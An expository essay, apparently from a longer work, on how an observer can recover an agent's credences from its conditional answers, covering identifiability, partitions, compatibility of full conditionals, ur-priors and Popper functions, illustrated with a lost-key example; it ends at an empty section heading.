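# Recovering an Agent's Credences from How It Revises Beliefs and Answers Conditional Questions

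## What does it mean to recover an agent's credences from its answers?

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). An observer cannot see credences directly and has to infer them from what the agent says and does. One way is to ask conditional queries, which are questions of the form "given E, how likely is H?" or "given E, what do you believe?"

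Suppose an agent has lost a key, which is in the desk (a), the car (b) or a coat pocket (c). We call these three possibilities worlds, meaning that exactly one of them is true and each is specific enough for the purpose. The agent has credence 0.5 in a, 0.3 in b and 0.2 in c. The observer does not know these numbers and asks three conditional queries.

| Taken as given | Answer for a | Answer for b | Answer for c |
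|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| a or c | 0.714 | 0 | 0.286 |
| b or c | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Within each row, the answers keep the proportions of the original credences. The first row puts a and b in the ratio 5 to 3, and the last row puts b and c in the ratio 3 to 2. The three credences are therefore in the ratio 5 to 3 to 2, and since they add up to 1, the observer can infer that they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This inference assumes that the agent's credences obey the laws of probability, that the agent works out conditional answers in a particular way, that it answers in exact numbers, and that it understands "given" as the observer does.

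### Credence, conditional credence and learning

Titelbaum's *Precise Credences* sets out the standard rules. No proposition has a negative credence, every tautology has credence 1, and when two propositions exclude each other, the credence in "one or the other" is the sum of their credences. An assignment that obeys these rules is a probability function. With three worlds there are eight propositions, one for each set of worlds, and the credences in the single worlds determine the rest. If those are 0.5 in a, 0.3 in b and 0.2 in c, then the agent has credence 0.8 in "a or b", 0.7 in "a or c", 0.5 in "b or c", 1 in "a or b or c", and 0 in the contradiction. Since the credences in the three worlds sum to 1, any two of them determine the whole function.

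A conditional credence is the agent's credence in H on the assumption that E. The usual formula is

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided P(E) is above zero.

For the first query this gives 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Titelbaum says the formula can be read either as a truth about what conditional credences are or as a standard that a rational agent's credences ought to meet. On the first reading, an observer can learn about the agent's unconditional credences from every conditional credence, but on the second, only if the agent meets the standard.

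A conditional credence is also easy to confuse with credence in an "if" sentence. Logicians read the simplest conditional as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. On that reading, "if the key is in the desk or the car, it is in the desk" is false only in world b, so the agent's credence in it is 0.7, while the conditional credence is 0.625. More sophisticated readings of "if" do not easily remove the problem. Titelbaum reports a result by the philosopher David Lewis that if conditional credences always matched the probabilities of conditional sentences, every proposition would be probabilistically independent of every other. Easwaran notes in *Conditional Probabilities* that some philosophers still defend a reading on which the two match, but an observer can hardly assume that the agent uses it.

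Conditionalization is the rule that when an agent learns exactly E, its new credence in H should equal its old P(H | E). If the agent searches the coat and finds no key, its credences should move to 0.625, 0.375 and 0, the numbers in the first row of the table. That row gives the agent's conditional credences now, before any search. An agent that conditionalizes will adopt those numbers as its new credences if it finds no key, but an agent with another update rule may adopt different ones.

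### When the answers fix the function

Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, give a framework from statistics that fits the problem well. It has a universe of candidates, a map from each candidate to what the observer would see, and a second map from each candidate to what the observer wants to know. Here the candidates are probability functions. Write A(P) for the full list of answers that an agent with function P would give to the observer's queries. The function is identifiable when, for any two candidates P and P′,

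A(P) = A(P′) only if P = P′.

Two credence functions that would produce the same answers to a set of questions are observationally equivalent, so no analysis of those answers can tell them apart. If an agent's answers vary around a stable value, repeating the questions can average out the variation, but it cannot distinguish between these functions. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) defines identification in terms of what unlimited data of a given type would reveal, which separates it from the problem of noisy or scarce data.

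Suppose the observer asks only the first query and hears 0.625 for a. If t is the agent's credence in "a or b", the agent's credences are 0.625t in a, 0.375t in b and 1 − t in c, where t can be any number above 0 and up to 1. The true function has t = 0.8. But t = 0.4 also fits the answer, and it gives credences of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.6, which make the coat the most likely place. This is called partial identification because the answer rules out some credence functions but leaves more than one.

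A set of candidates can still be informative. Every function in this set assigns at most 0.625 to a and makes a more likely than b. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) call a feature identifiable when all observationally equivalent candidates agree on it, so the ordering of a and b is identifiable here, although the function is not. Titelbaum gives a similar example with no conditional query. Bob is certain that if P then Q (in the simple sense of "if"), and is twice as confident of P as of not-P. His credence in not-P must therefore be 1/3. Not-Q can be true only if P is false, so his credence in not-Q is between 0 and 1/3.

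Adding the query about "b or c" determines the credence function of the agent with the key, but it would not do so for every agent. An agent might answer 1 for a given "a or b", and 0 for b given "b or c". Its credence in b must then be zero, but the two answers don't determine how it divides the rest between a and c. Basse and Bojinov distinguish identifiability at a particular observation from identifiability everywhere, and these two queries provide only the first. An observer who assumes that the agent's function is regular, meaning that every world gets a credence above zero, rules out this case and has identifiability everywhere. Lewbel points out that identification always requires a model, in the sense of a set of assumptions about whatever produced the data, which here is the agent.

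### Present credences, starting credences and the revision plan

An observer trying to learn an agent's probabilities could be looking for its present credences, the credences it had before it received any evidence, or its revision plan, which specifies what it would come to believe after each possible piece of evidence. Recovering one of these does not guarantee recovering the others.

Suppose the agent also considered a fourth place, a drawer d, but has searched it and found it empty. Its initial credences in a, b, c and d might have been 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.50, or they might have been 0.45, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.10. Conditionalizing on "not d" yields credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in a, b and c either way, so no query about the desk, the car and the coat will show whether the agent's initial credence in the drawer was 0.50 or 0.10.

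It is also difficult to recover the credences an agent started with. Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* examines a family of rules on which an agent's credences should equal its "ur-priors" conditional on its total present evidence. Authors use "ur-priors" to mean the credences the agent actually began with, the credences it should have if it had no evidence, or its standards for judging evidence. Only the first is a fact about the agent's past. If the agent made a mistake in an earlier update, an observer who assumes correct updating and reasons backwards may arrive at credences the agent never had.

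The revision plan is closer to what an observer can see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes a tradition that treats a list of current beliefs as an inadequate picture of a belief state and focuses on the agent's dispositions to update. An observer could in principle write down such a plan, with one row for each thing the agent might learn, without mentioning credences. If the plan is in numbers, the row for learning nothing new already contains the agent's present credences, so there is little left to recover. Recovery becomes hard when the observer cannot ask for that row, or when the entries are coarser than numbers.

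### What kind of answer the observer gets

Beliefs and reports of them can be classificatory, comparative or quantitative, in Titelbaum's terms. Numerical answers give the most information, but they are evidence about credences only if the agent can report its credences accurately and has no reason to adjust or round them.

Comparing propositions is less demanding for the agent. The agent with the lost key would say that a is likelier than b, that b is likelier than c, that c is likelier than a contradiction, and that a is exactly as likely as "b or c". The last comparison fixes the credence in a at 0.5. Together with the others, it places the credence in b strictly between 0.25 and 0.5, and the credence in c is the rest of the remaining 0.5. So even a complete ranking of all eight propositions leaves a range of candidates, and it narrows them to that range only if the agent's comparisons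 reflect a single probability function.

If the answers report yes-or-no beliefs, the observer needs a rule linking belief to credence. A common proposal, the Lockean thesis, is that an agent believes whatever has a credence at or above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the agent believes "a or b" (0.8) and "a or c" (0.7). Together these entail a, which the agent does not believe (0.5). So the threshold rule conflicts with the common requirement that a belief set contain all the logical consequences of its members. An observer has to decide which of the two to assume before drawing any conclusion about credences.

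An agent's choices depend on its desires as well as its credences. An agent that will pay up to 50 pence for a ticket worth £1 if the key is in the desk seems to have credence 0.5 in a, but only if it values each extra penny equally and neither likes nor dislikes gambling. Text has to be interpreted first, because "it's probably in the desk" doesn't correspond to a single number. This is harder when the speaker is a language model, because it is not obvious which of its outputs express a credence at all.

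### Learning, supposing and hearing a report

Using the word "given" involves another assumption, because there is more than one way to suppose something. Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022), in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, distinguish two, with an example adapted from Ernest Adams. If we suppose that Oswald *didn't* shoot Kennedy, we conclude that someone else did. If we suppose that Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, we conclude that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed. The first supposition is indicative, and people handle it by asking what they would conclude if they learned it was true. The second is subjunctive, and concerns how things would have gone. Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, explain the difference causally. In the subjunctive case the agent holds the history of the supposed event fixed, while in the indicative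 case it may revise its view of that history too.

Indicative and subjunctive supposition can produce different numbers from the same credences. Conditionalization is the standard model of indicative supposition. For subjunctive supposition, Eva and colleagues use Lewis's imaging rule, which moves the credence of each excluded world to the most similar remaining world. Suppose we ask the agent where the key would have been if it had not been in the desk, and the agent regards the coat as the closest alternative. Imaging moves the desk's entire 0.5 to the coat, giving 0.3 for the car and 0.7 for the coat, whereas conditionalization gives 0.6 and 0.4. An observer who mistook the imaging answers for conditional credences would conclude that the agent thinks the coat is more than twice as likely as the car, when it thinks the car is more likely.

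Even indicative supposing may not match learning. Bonanno, in *Supposing and learning*, argues on theoretical grounds that the two differ in important ways, and Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, tested whether they match among Princeton undergraduates. In their third experiment, one group saw on a website that Bill Clinton had won (or lost) a particular swing state in the 1992 presidential election, then estimated the probability that he had won (or lost) another. A second group only supposed the first result. The learners' average estimate was 0.64 and the supposers' was 0.53, barely above the 0.51 of a control group that had no first result to consider. In two earlier experiments, with decks of cards, learners and supposers gave nearly the same average answer, but the supposers' estimates were further from the true proportions in the deck (off by an average of 0.16 against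 0.09 in the first experiment, and 0.21 against 0.13 in the second). Each group had only 20 people, and nobody answered in both conditions, so the results are better evidence about averages than about any individual's consistency. Still, an observer who used suppositional questions in the third experiment would have concluded that people saw almost no connection between one state's result and another's, even though the people who learned the first result answered as if there was one.

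Hearing someone assert E can also affect credences differently from learning only that E is true. Suppose a friend knows where the key is and gives a true hint that always names the desk and one other place. If the key is in the desk, the friend tosses a coin to choose between "desk or car" and "desk or coat". The agent hears "desk or car". The chance that the key was in the desk and the friend would give this hint was 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For the car, it was 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The agent should now have credence 0.25 / 0.55, about 0.455, in the desk, and should look in the car first. An agent that learned only that the key was not in the coat would have credence 0.625 in the desk.

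In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern analyse puzzles of this kind, including the Monty Hall problem. Conditioning on the content of a report gives the right answer only when the report was equally likely in every world that has nonzero credence and in which the report is true. The friend's hint does not meet this condition, because the friend had a one-half chance of giving it if the key was in the desk and was certain to give it if the key was in the car. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) attributes the error to using a space of possibilities too small to represent how the speaker chooses what to reveal. Both works assume that reports are true. If the friend might be lying or mistaken, the agent should not even become certain that the key is in one of the two places. Because "given E" and "given that I have told you E" are different questions, an agent may reasonably give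 an observer different answers to them.

### Why the credences are worth having

One reason to recover credences is to predict the agent's other answers. An observer who has the first and last rows of the table can work out the middle row without asking for it. The number of questions avoided this way grows quickly with the number of worlds. Ten worlds allow 1,023 different consistent pieces of evidence, but nine numbers describe the whole probability function and determine the answer to every conditional query whose condition has a credence above zero.

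The other reason is to explain choices. An agent may sensibly look in the coat first, even if it thinks the desk is more likely, when the coat is within reach and the desk is two floors up. To explain that choice, an observer needs to know how likely the agent thinks each place is and how bad a wasted trip would be for it. MacFarlane (2023), in *Belief*, finds it hard to see how an adequate theory of rational behaviour could work without some graded notion of belief.

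There is less agreement about what a credence is. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined it as a betting rate, but people's betting varies over time. According to Titelbaum, the current view is looser and treats a credence as a mental state with many links to behaviour and other attitudes. *What are degrees of belief?* argues that the leading accounts in terms of bets and preferences all fail. Titelbaum also mentions theorists who treat credences as a convenient model of a much more complicated system. For them, when two credence functions fit everything an agent would say or do, there may be no fact about which one the agent has. Someone who takes credences to be real mental states can hold that there is such a fact, even if no query would reveal it.

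## When do conditional probabilities fix a single probability function?

Consider an agent whose credences form a probability function, and which conditionalizes and reports exact numbers. The observer can recover the whole function with one query, by asking how likely each world is given a tautology T, such as "the key is in the desk or it isn't". A tautology has credence 1, so

P(H | T) = P(H and T) / P(T) = P(H).

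Any other proposition the agent is certain of would work equally well. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wrote his axioms of inductive logic for conditional probabilities only, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* notes that probabilities conditional on a tautology can then serve as unconditional probabilities.

Often the observer can't ask this question. The agent may already have evidence when the observer meets it, or the only records may be of what it thought after particular tests. Game theorists often face this problem because they model players who already have private information and may never have lacked it.

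### Chaining ratios

Without the tautology, the observer can compare worlds two at a time. Given "a or b", the agent's credences in the worlds a and b are P(a) / P(a or b) and P(b) / P(a or b). Dividing one by the other cancels the denominator:

P(a | a or b) / P(b | a or b) = P(a) / P(b).

For the agent with the lost key, this gives the ratios of 5 to 3 (desk to car) and 3 to 2 (car to coat) that fixed its credences at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

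The calculation is the same for any number of worlds. Number them from 1 to n, and let rᵢ be the credence in world i + 1 divided by the credence in world i. Then

P(world 1) = 1 / (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂⋯rₙ₋₁),

and multiplying by the ratios gives the rest.

The answers fix a single regular function if the queries link every world to every other, directly or through other worlds. Two worlds are linked when both are possible under the condition of some query and the agent gives both a credence above zero. The links do not have to form a single line from world 1 to world n. If they leave two separate groups, many functions fit, because multiplying every credence in one group by the same positive number and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives a different function with the same answers. A world with credence zero can break a chain of links, and the formula for conditional credence is undefined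 when the condition has credence zero.

The observer therefore loses little without the tautology query if other queries remain available. With ten worlds, two queries are enough if the agent reports its credence in every world each time, once conditional on "not world 10" and once conditional on "world 9 or world 10".

Rounding can cause larger errors. If the agent with the lost key rounds 0.625 to 0.6, both ratios become 3 to 2 and the observer infers credences of about 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. Errors also build up along a chain. If each of nine successive ratios is 5 per cent too high, the ratio between the two ends is 55 per cent too high. The observer can limit this by comparing every world with the same reference world, so that no two worlds are more than two steps apart. The observer can also ask directly for a ratio that the chain already implies. The chain implies a ratio of 5 to 2 between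 the desk and the coat, so a different answer would be a sign of rounding, a mistake or incoherence.

### When the evidence always comes from one partition

Suppose another agent thinks the key is in a desk, a coat, a car or a shed, and will learn only whether it is indoors (desk or coat) or outdoors (car or shed). The observer finds out what credences the agent would have in each case. Given "indoors", they are 0.8 in the desk and 0.2 in the coat. Given "outdoors", they are 0.6 in the car and 0.4 in the shed. At least two quite different probability functions give these answers.

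| | Desk | Coat | Car | Shed | Indoors in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Second function | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.1 |

"Indoors" and "outdoors" form a partition, a set of propositions, called cells, exactly one of which must be true. No answer compares a world in one cell with a world in the other, so the answers do not show how likely the agent thinks it is that the key is indoors.

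This situation is common. Easwaran reviews the main uses of conditional probability in theories of rational belief and finds that, in each, the propositions people condition on form a partition. The cells are the pieces of evidence an agent might receive when it updates, the rival hypotheses when it tests hypotheses, and the available acts when it makes a decision. An observer who collects only the conditional credences that one of these tasks requires will never get an answer that connects two cells.

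Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, describes everything that such an observer cannot rule out. Samet's model has a finite set of states, a partition of them, and for each cell the probability function that the agent would hold after learning that cell. A prior is any probability function that yields those later functions by conditionalization, for every cell to which it gives a positive probability. The set of priors is the convex hull of the later functions, which means the set of all their weighted averages. For the agent with four places to search, every prior has the form

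w × (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) + (1 − w) × (0, 0, 0.6, 0.4),

where w is a number from 0 to 1. Setting w to 0.5 gives the first function in the table, and 0.1 gives the second.

Every average works because conditionalizing it on "indoors" removes the outdoor part and rescales what is left, so w cancels out. There can be no other priors, because an agent's credence in any proposition is the average of its conditional credences across the cells, weighted by its credences in the cells. If the observer assumes that the agent's function is regular, w cannot be 0 or 1, but it can still be anything in between.

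The observer still learns something about the agent's credences in propositions that cut across the cells. The credence in "desk or car" is 0.8w + 0.6(1 − w), so it must be between 0.6 and 0.8 whatever w is. If a proposition had the same conditional credence in both cells, its unconditional credence would be that number too. One query that crosses the cells would determine w. For example, the agent's credence in the desk given "desk or car" is 0.571 under the first function and 0.129 under the second. With n cells, the observer needs n − 1 connecting queries.

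### Evidence from overlapping partitions

A second partition can provide the missing connections. Suppose the desk and the car have locks and the coat and the shed do not, and the observer also asks what the agent would think given "locked" and given "unlocked". The answers now fix the agent's function, because "indoors" connects the desk to the coat, "locked" connects the desk to the car, and "outdoors" connects the car to the shed.

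Samet (1996), in *Common Priors and Markov Chains*, proves a general result of this kind about whether one prior could have produced the current beliefs of several agents with different partitions. If each agent gives a positive probability to every state in its cell, there is at most one such common prior on each cell of the "meet", which is the finest partition that is coarser than every agent's own. The same mathematics applies when the partitions represent different things that a single agent might learn. The cells of the meet are then the groups of worlds that the queries connect. In the example, all four places form a single group.

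Samet also shows how repeated averaging leads to the prior. Suppose the observer wants to find the credence in the desk of the agent whose credences are 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. That credence is 0.8 given "indoors" and 0 given "outdoors". The observer then calculates the value the agent would expect this number to have after learning about the lock. Given "locked", the agent's credence in the desk is 4/7 and its credence in the car is 3/7, so the expected value is 4/7 × 0.8, or 0.457. Given "unlocked", it is 0.267. Averaging these two values using the agent's credences about the lock gives 0.419 given "indoors" and 0.381 given "outdoors". The next round gives 0.403 and 0.394, and the values continue to approach 0.4, the agent's unconditional credence in the desk. When the queries connect all the worlds, a prior that fits every answer exists only if, for every quantity the observer might average,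 the limit is the same regardless of the order of the partitions.

### Each variable given the others

Statisticians usually state this problem in terms of variables. Here X is "indoors or outdoors" and Y is "locked or unlocked". The observer knows the agent's credences about X given each value of Y, and about Y given each value of X. These are called full conditionals because each gives the credences about one variable given the values of all the others. The question is whether they determine the joint function, which gives the credence in each combination of values.

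Dividing one conditional by the other removes the joint credence from the calculation:

P(x | y) / P(y | x) = P(x) / P(y).

For the agent with credences 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, P(indoors | locked) is 0.571 and P(locked | indoors) is 0.8, so their ratio is 0.714. For "outdoors", the probabilities are 0.429 and 0.6, and the ratio is again 0.714. These ratios equal P(indoors)/P(locked) and P(outdoors)/P(locked), so "indoors" and "outdoors" must be equally likely, each with credence 0.5. Multiplying 0.5 by the probabilities of "locked" and "unlocked" given each location gives the four joint credences.

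Not every set of answers fits a joint probability function. Arnold, Castillo and Sarabia (2001), in *Conditionally Specified Distributions*, set out a theorem that Arnold and Press published in 1989. Two sets of conditionals are compatible, meaning that some joint function has both, exactly when they have zeros in the same places and the ratio P(x | y) / P(y | x) can be written as a function of x times a function of y. If x has infinitely many possible values, the function of x must also have a finite total. In one of the book's examples, the ratio is y/x for positive x and y. This ratio has the required form, but 1/x has an infinite total over the positive numbers, so no joint probability function exists.

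The next table compares the agent just described with one whose answers are incompatible.

| Query | Compatible answers | Incompatible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Locked, given indoors | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Locked, given outdoors | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Indoors, given locked | 0.571 | 0.5 |
| Indoors, given unlocked | 0.333 | 0.5 |

In the right-hand column, the ratio method gives two different results. Using the answers about "locked", P(indoors) / P(outdoors) is (0.5 / 0.8) / (0.5 / 0.6), or 0.75. Using "unlocked", it is (0.5 / 0.2) / (0.5 / 0.4), or 2. The agent treats being indoors as evidence that the place has a lock, but does not treat a lock as evidence that the place is indoors. No probability function allows this, because if one proposition raises the probability of a second, the second must also raise the probability of the first.

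When none of the answers is zero, the observer can check compatibility by comparing odds ratios, as Slavkovic and Sullivant explain in *The Space of Compatible Full Conditionals is a Unimodular Toric Variety*. In the left-hand column, the odds of "locked" are 4 to 1 indoors and 1.5 to 1 outdoors, so the odds ratio is 2.67. The answers about "indoors" also give 2.67, so the two sets of answers are compatible. In the right-hand column, the two odds ratios are 2.67 and 1, so the answers are incompatible.

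This test can miss an inconsistency when some answers are zero. Slavkovic and Sullivant describe two variables with three values each, where three of the nine combinations are impossible. None of the odds ratios disagree, because each is zero or undefined. But the conditionals connect the other six combinations in a loop, and multiplying the ratios around the loop gives 2. It should give 1, since the loop ends where it began. So an observer has to check every loop, including the long ones.

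Real answers will rarely be compatible, if only because people round. Arnold and colleagues suggest finding the joint function that fits the answers most closely. They compare each joint credence with the value that a stated conditional implies for it, and use linear programming to find the function whose largest discrepancy is smallest. For the incompatible agent, the best function has credences of 0.375 in the desk, 0.125 in the coat, 0.325 in the car and 0.175 in the shed, and no discrepancy is greater than 0.025. Its values for the four queries are 0.75, 0.65, 0.54 and 0.42. Arnold and colleagues also mention a measure from information theory, which may select a different function. So if the agent's answers are incoherent, the result depends partly on how the observer measures closeness.

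An agent's conditional probabilities can be compatible with each other and still fit more than one joint probability function. Suppose an agent is certain that two lamps are on the same switch. Given that one lamp is on, it is certain that the other is on, and given that one is off, it is certain that the other is off. These answers are the full conditionals, but they do not determine how likely the agent thinks it is that the lamps are on. Arnold and colleagues give a similar example with continuous variables, in which the probability is spread over two separate squares and any division of it between them yields the same conditionals.

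A positivity condition rules out such cases. Yu, in *Markov Random Fields*, explains it as the requirement that values which can occur singly can also occur together. In 1974, the statistician Julian Besag proved that under this condition the full conditionals of any finite number of variables determine their joint function. The reason is that the observer can move between any two worlds by changing one variable at a time. With three yes-or-no variables, for example,

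P(1,1,1) / P(0,0,0) = [P(1,1,1) / P(0,1,1)] × [P(0,1,1) / P(0,0,1)] × [P(0,0,1) / P(0,0,0)].

Each bracket compares two worlds that differ in one variable, so a full conditional gives the ratio. Positivity ensures that no world along the way has credence zero. This condition is stronger than necessary, because connected links are enough. For two variables with finitely many values, *An alternative approach for compatibility of two discrete conditional distributions* (2017) tests whether a joint function exists and whether it is unique by calculating the rank of a matrix, even when some answers are zero.

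When there are more than two variables, an agent's credences about each variable given just one other are not enough to fix a single probability function, as Arnold and colleagues point out. Suppose one agent thinks that three coins are fair and independent. Another thinks that the first two are fair and independent, but is certain that the total number of heads will be even. Given the result of any one coin, both agents have credence 0.5 that any other coin landed heads. Given that any two coins landed heads, the first agent has credence 0.5 that the remaining coin did too, while the second has credence 0.

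### Credences before any evidence

These results also show how much an observer can learn about an agent's ur-priors. If the agent follows the rule that Meacham examines, so that its credences equal its ur-priors conditional on its total present evidence E, then for every world w compatible with E,

ur-prior(w) = s × present credence(w),

where s is the ur-prior probability of E. The other 1 − s can be spread in any way over the worlds that E excludes. Present credences therefore fix the ur-priors only inside E, and only up to the scale factor s. For the agent that had searched a drawer, s was 0.5 on one of its possible histories and 0.9 on the other. This is the partition problem again, except that the observer sees the answers for just one cell.

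Watching the agent forget evidence can help, but watching it learn more does not, because each new piece of evidence excludes further worlds. On Meacham's rule, an agent that learns that a fair coin landed heads and then loses this evidence should return to a credence of 0.5, whereas ordinary conditionalization would keep it certain of heads. Suppose the agent that searched the drawer forgets doing so and then learns that the key isn't in the desk. Its credences in the car, the coat and the drawer will be 0.2, 0.133 and 0.667 on the first history, and 0.491, 0.327 and 0.182 on the second. The car and the coat were possible both before and after the change, so they connect the two sets of answers and we can recover all four ur-priors.

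What the observer has recovered depends on what ur-priors are. If they are initial credences, some agents may have none (Meacham mentions an immortal being that has always existed). Others start out with evidence, like the robot Meacham imagines that has E in its memory when someone first switches it on. Even a perfect record of the robot's initial credences would not show how it would have weighed the possibilities that E excludes.

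On a second, functional reading, an ur-prior is any function that gives the agent's credences at every time when conditionalized on the agent's evidence at that time. An agent may then have several ur-priors. Meacham's example is an agent that gives some world zero credence throughout its life. If two functions fit all the agent's credences and evidence over its lifetime, both are ur-priors, and there is no further fact for an observer to discover about which is the right one.

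Meacham prefers a third reading, on which ur-priors represent the agent's evidential standards. These standards are features of the agent's present state of mind, such as its dispositions to form beliefs or its views about what it ought to believe, and they can change. In the version Meacham finds most promising, a rational agent's credences follow the rational function that best fits its standards, even if the standards are flawed. An observer could recover that function completely and still not know the standards, since different flawed standards may have the same best fit.

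### Carnap's credence and credibility

Late in his career, Carnap distinguished an agent's credence at a given time from its credibility function, a standing disposition that determines what its credence would be given any evidence. *Probability Logic and Logical Probability* (Levi 2007) describes a similar idea, a confirmational commitment, which is a rule that assigns a state of probability judgement to every state of full belief the agent might be in. If the rule satisfies conditionalization, the judgements the agent would make in complete ignorance determine all the others. Recovering the standing function is therefore equivalent to learning how an agent with no evidence would answer the tautology query.

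Carnap required credibility functions, but not credences, to be symmetric. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a symmetric function must treat individuals alike before there is any evidence about them, which amounts to what de Finetti called exchangeability. Suppose an agent with a symmetric credibility function considers two coin tosses, learns that the first landed heads, and now has credence 2/3 in heads on the second. It can rationally give "heads then tails" credence 1/3 and "tails then heads" credence 0, but its credibility function must give those two sequences the same value. The observer can therefore infer that the credibility values of "two heads", "heads then tails" and "tails then heads" are in the ratio 2 to 1 to 1, even though the evidence has excluded the last of them. The value for "two tails" remains unknown. This inference depends on assuming symmetry,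 because an agent that does not meet Carnap's requirement could give the same answers.

Carnap and Levi disagree about whether the standing function can change. On Levi's account of Carnap, a mature agent's credibility function is permanent. Levi thinks this is a serious mistake and that agents sometimes have good reason to revise their confirmational commitments. The disagreement matters to an observer because combining answers from different times is safe only if the function stays the same. Suppose the agent has credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the desk, the car and the coat, and on Monday it tells the observer that its credences in the desk and the car are in the ratio 5 to 3. On Tuesday it revises its commitments without new evidence, and its credences become 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The observer then asks about the car and the coat and hears that they are equally likely. Chaining the two answers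 gives 0.455, 0.273 and 0.273, which the agent did not hold on either day. With only two queries there is no loop to check, so the observer could not detect the mistake from the answers.

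## What do answers about events of probability zero add?

The ratio formula is undefined when the condition has a credence of zero, because it would require dividing 0 by 0. But agents sometimes discover that they were wrong about something they were certain of, and they then form new credences.

Suppose Ada and Ben are both certain that the key is in the desk. Ada thinks that if it isn't there, it is probably in the car. Ben thinks that in that case it is probably in the coat.

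| Taken as given | Ada (desk, car, coat) | Ben (desk, car, coat) |
|---|---|---|
| A tautology | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Desk or car | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Desk or coat | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car or coat | 0, 0.9, 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.9 |

The two have the same present credences but different revision plans, so an observer who knows only their present credences cannot predict where either will look after finding the desk empty.

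Game theorists care about such cases because a player's best move can depend on what an opponent would believe after a move the opponent was certain nobody would make. Watching people play may never reveal those beliefs, since that move may never happen. In *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games*, Siniscalchi (2022) points out that under the usual standard of rational play, observed behaviour cannot test assumptions about beliefs at points the players do not expect to reach. Siniscalchi proposes a stricter standard, under which suitable side bets can test some of these assumptions.

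### Popper functions

A Popper function, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, takes conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by a ratio. It gives a number Π(y | x) for every proposition y and every consistent proposition x, including those with an unconditional probability of zero. Lindström and Rabinowicz, in *On Probabilistic Representation of Nonprobabilistic Belief Revision*, use four axioms, which apply whenever the terms in them are defined:

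1. Π(x | x) = 1. Given that the key is in the car, the agent is certain that it is in the car.
2. For any fixed x, the numbers Π(y | x) form a probability function. Each row of the table above must therefore add up to 1.
3. If x and y are logically equivalent, then Π(z | x) = Π(z | y). The wording of the condition makes no difference.
4. Π(x and y | z) = Π(x | z) × Π(y | x and z).

When Π(x | z) is above zero, we can divide both sides of the fourth axiom by it and get the ratio formula back. When it is zero, the axiom does not determine the last term. For Ada, let z be a tautology, x "car or coat" and y "car". The axiom then requires that 0 = 0 × Π(car | car or coat), which holds for any value of Π(car | car or coat), so the axiom allows both Ada's 0.9 and Ben's 0.1.

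The fourth axiom does restrict how answers about null evidence (evidence with a credence of zero) relate to each other. Suppose Ada also considers a shed, and given "not the desk" has credences of 0.5 in the car, 0.3 in the coat and 0.2 in the shed. Given "car or coat", Ada must then have credences of 0.625 in the car and 0.375 in the coat, even though "not the desk" and "car or coat" both currently have a credence of zero.

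When there are finitely many worlds, an observer can use this to recover an entire Popper function. The method comes from a proof in Halpern's *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*. The observer asks for the agent's credences given a tautology, sets aside every world with a credence above zero, and asks again given that the true world is among those remaining, repeating this until no worlds are left. The answer to any other conditional query then follows from the earliest answer that gives the condition a positive probability. Two queries are enough for Ada. With ten worlds, the observer might need nine, if each answer expresses certainty about a single world.

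However, the observer has to be free to choose the conditions. In many models of games, the only conditions are things a player could learn during play, and Halpern shows that different underlying beliefs can then produce the same answers.

### What the present credences leave open

Lindström and Rabinowicz connect Popper functions with rules for changing credences. They define a probability revision operation as a rule that takes any probability function P and any consistent proposition x to a new function P∗x. Its axioms, which they credit to the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, are close counterparts of the ones above. The new function must give x probability 1, equal the result of ordinary conditionalization on x when P(x) > 0, and be the same for logically equivalent propositions. Under the last axiom, if P∗x gives y a positive probability, then revising P by "x and y" gives the same result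 as revising P by x and then conditionalizing on y.

For a single starting function P, a set of revisions that obeys these axioms is a Popper function that equals P when the condition is a tautology. A revision operation covers every starting function, so it amounts to assigning such a Popper function to each probability function. Lindström and Rabinowicz show that revision operations and these assignments correspond one-to-one.

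The revision plan therefore fixes the agent's present credences, but the reverse holds only if those credences are regular. A construction in the same paper gives each probability function P an ordering of all probability functions, with P first. To revise P by x, the agent takes the earliest function in the ordering that gives x a positive probability and conditionalizes it on x. Every choice of orderings satisfies the axioms, so the axioms do not limit which function an agent falls back on when it learns something it had given probability zero.

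Ada and Ben can differ for two reasons. They may follow different revision operations, in which case an observer who knew Ada's operation could work out her plan from her present credences. Or a belief state may contain more than a probability function. Lindström and Rabinowicz consider treating belief states as basic, so that two states can share a probability function and still lead to different revisions. They introduce this idea to deal with a related problem about yes-or-no beliefs, but it applies equally well here. On this view, Ada and Ben have different beliefs now, even though their unconditional credences are the same.

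### Ranked lists and infinitesimals

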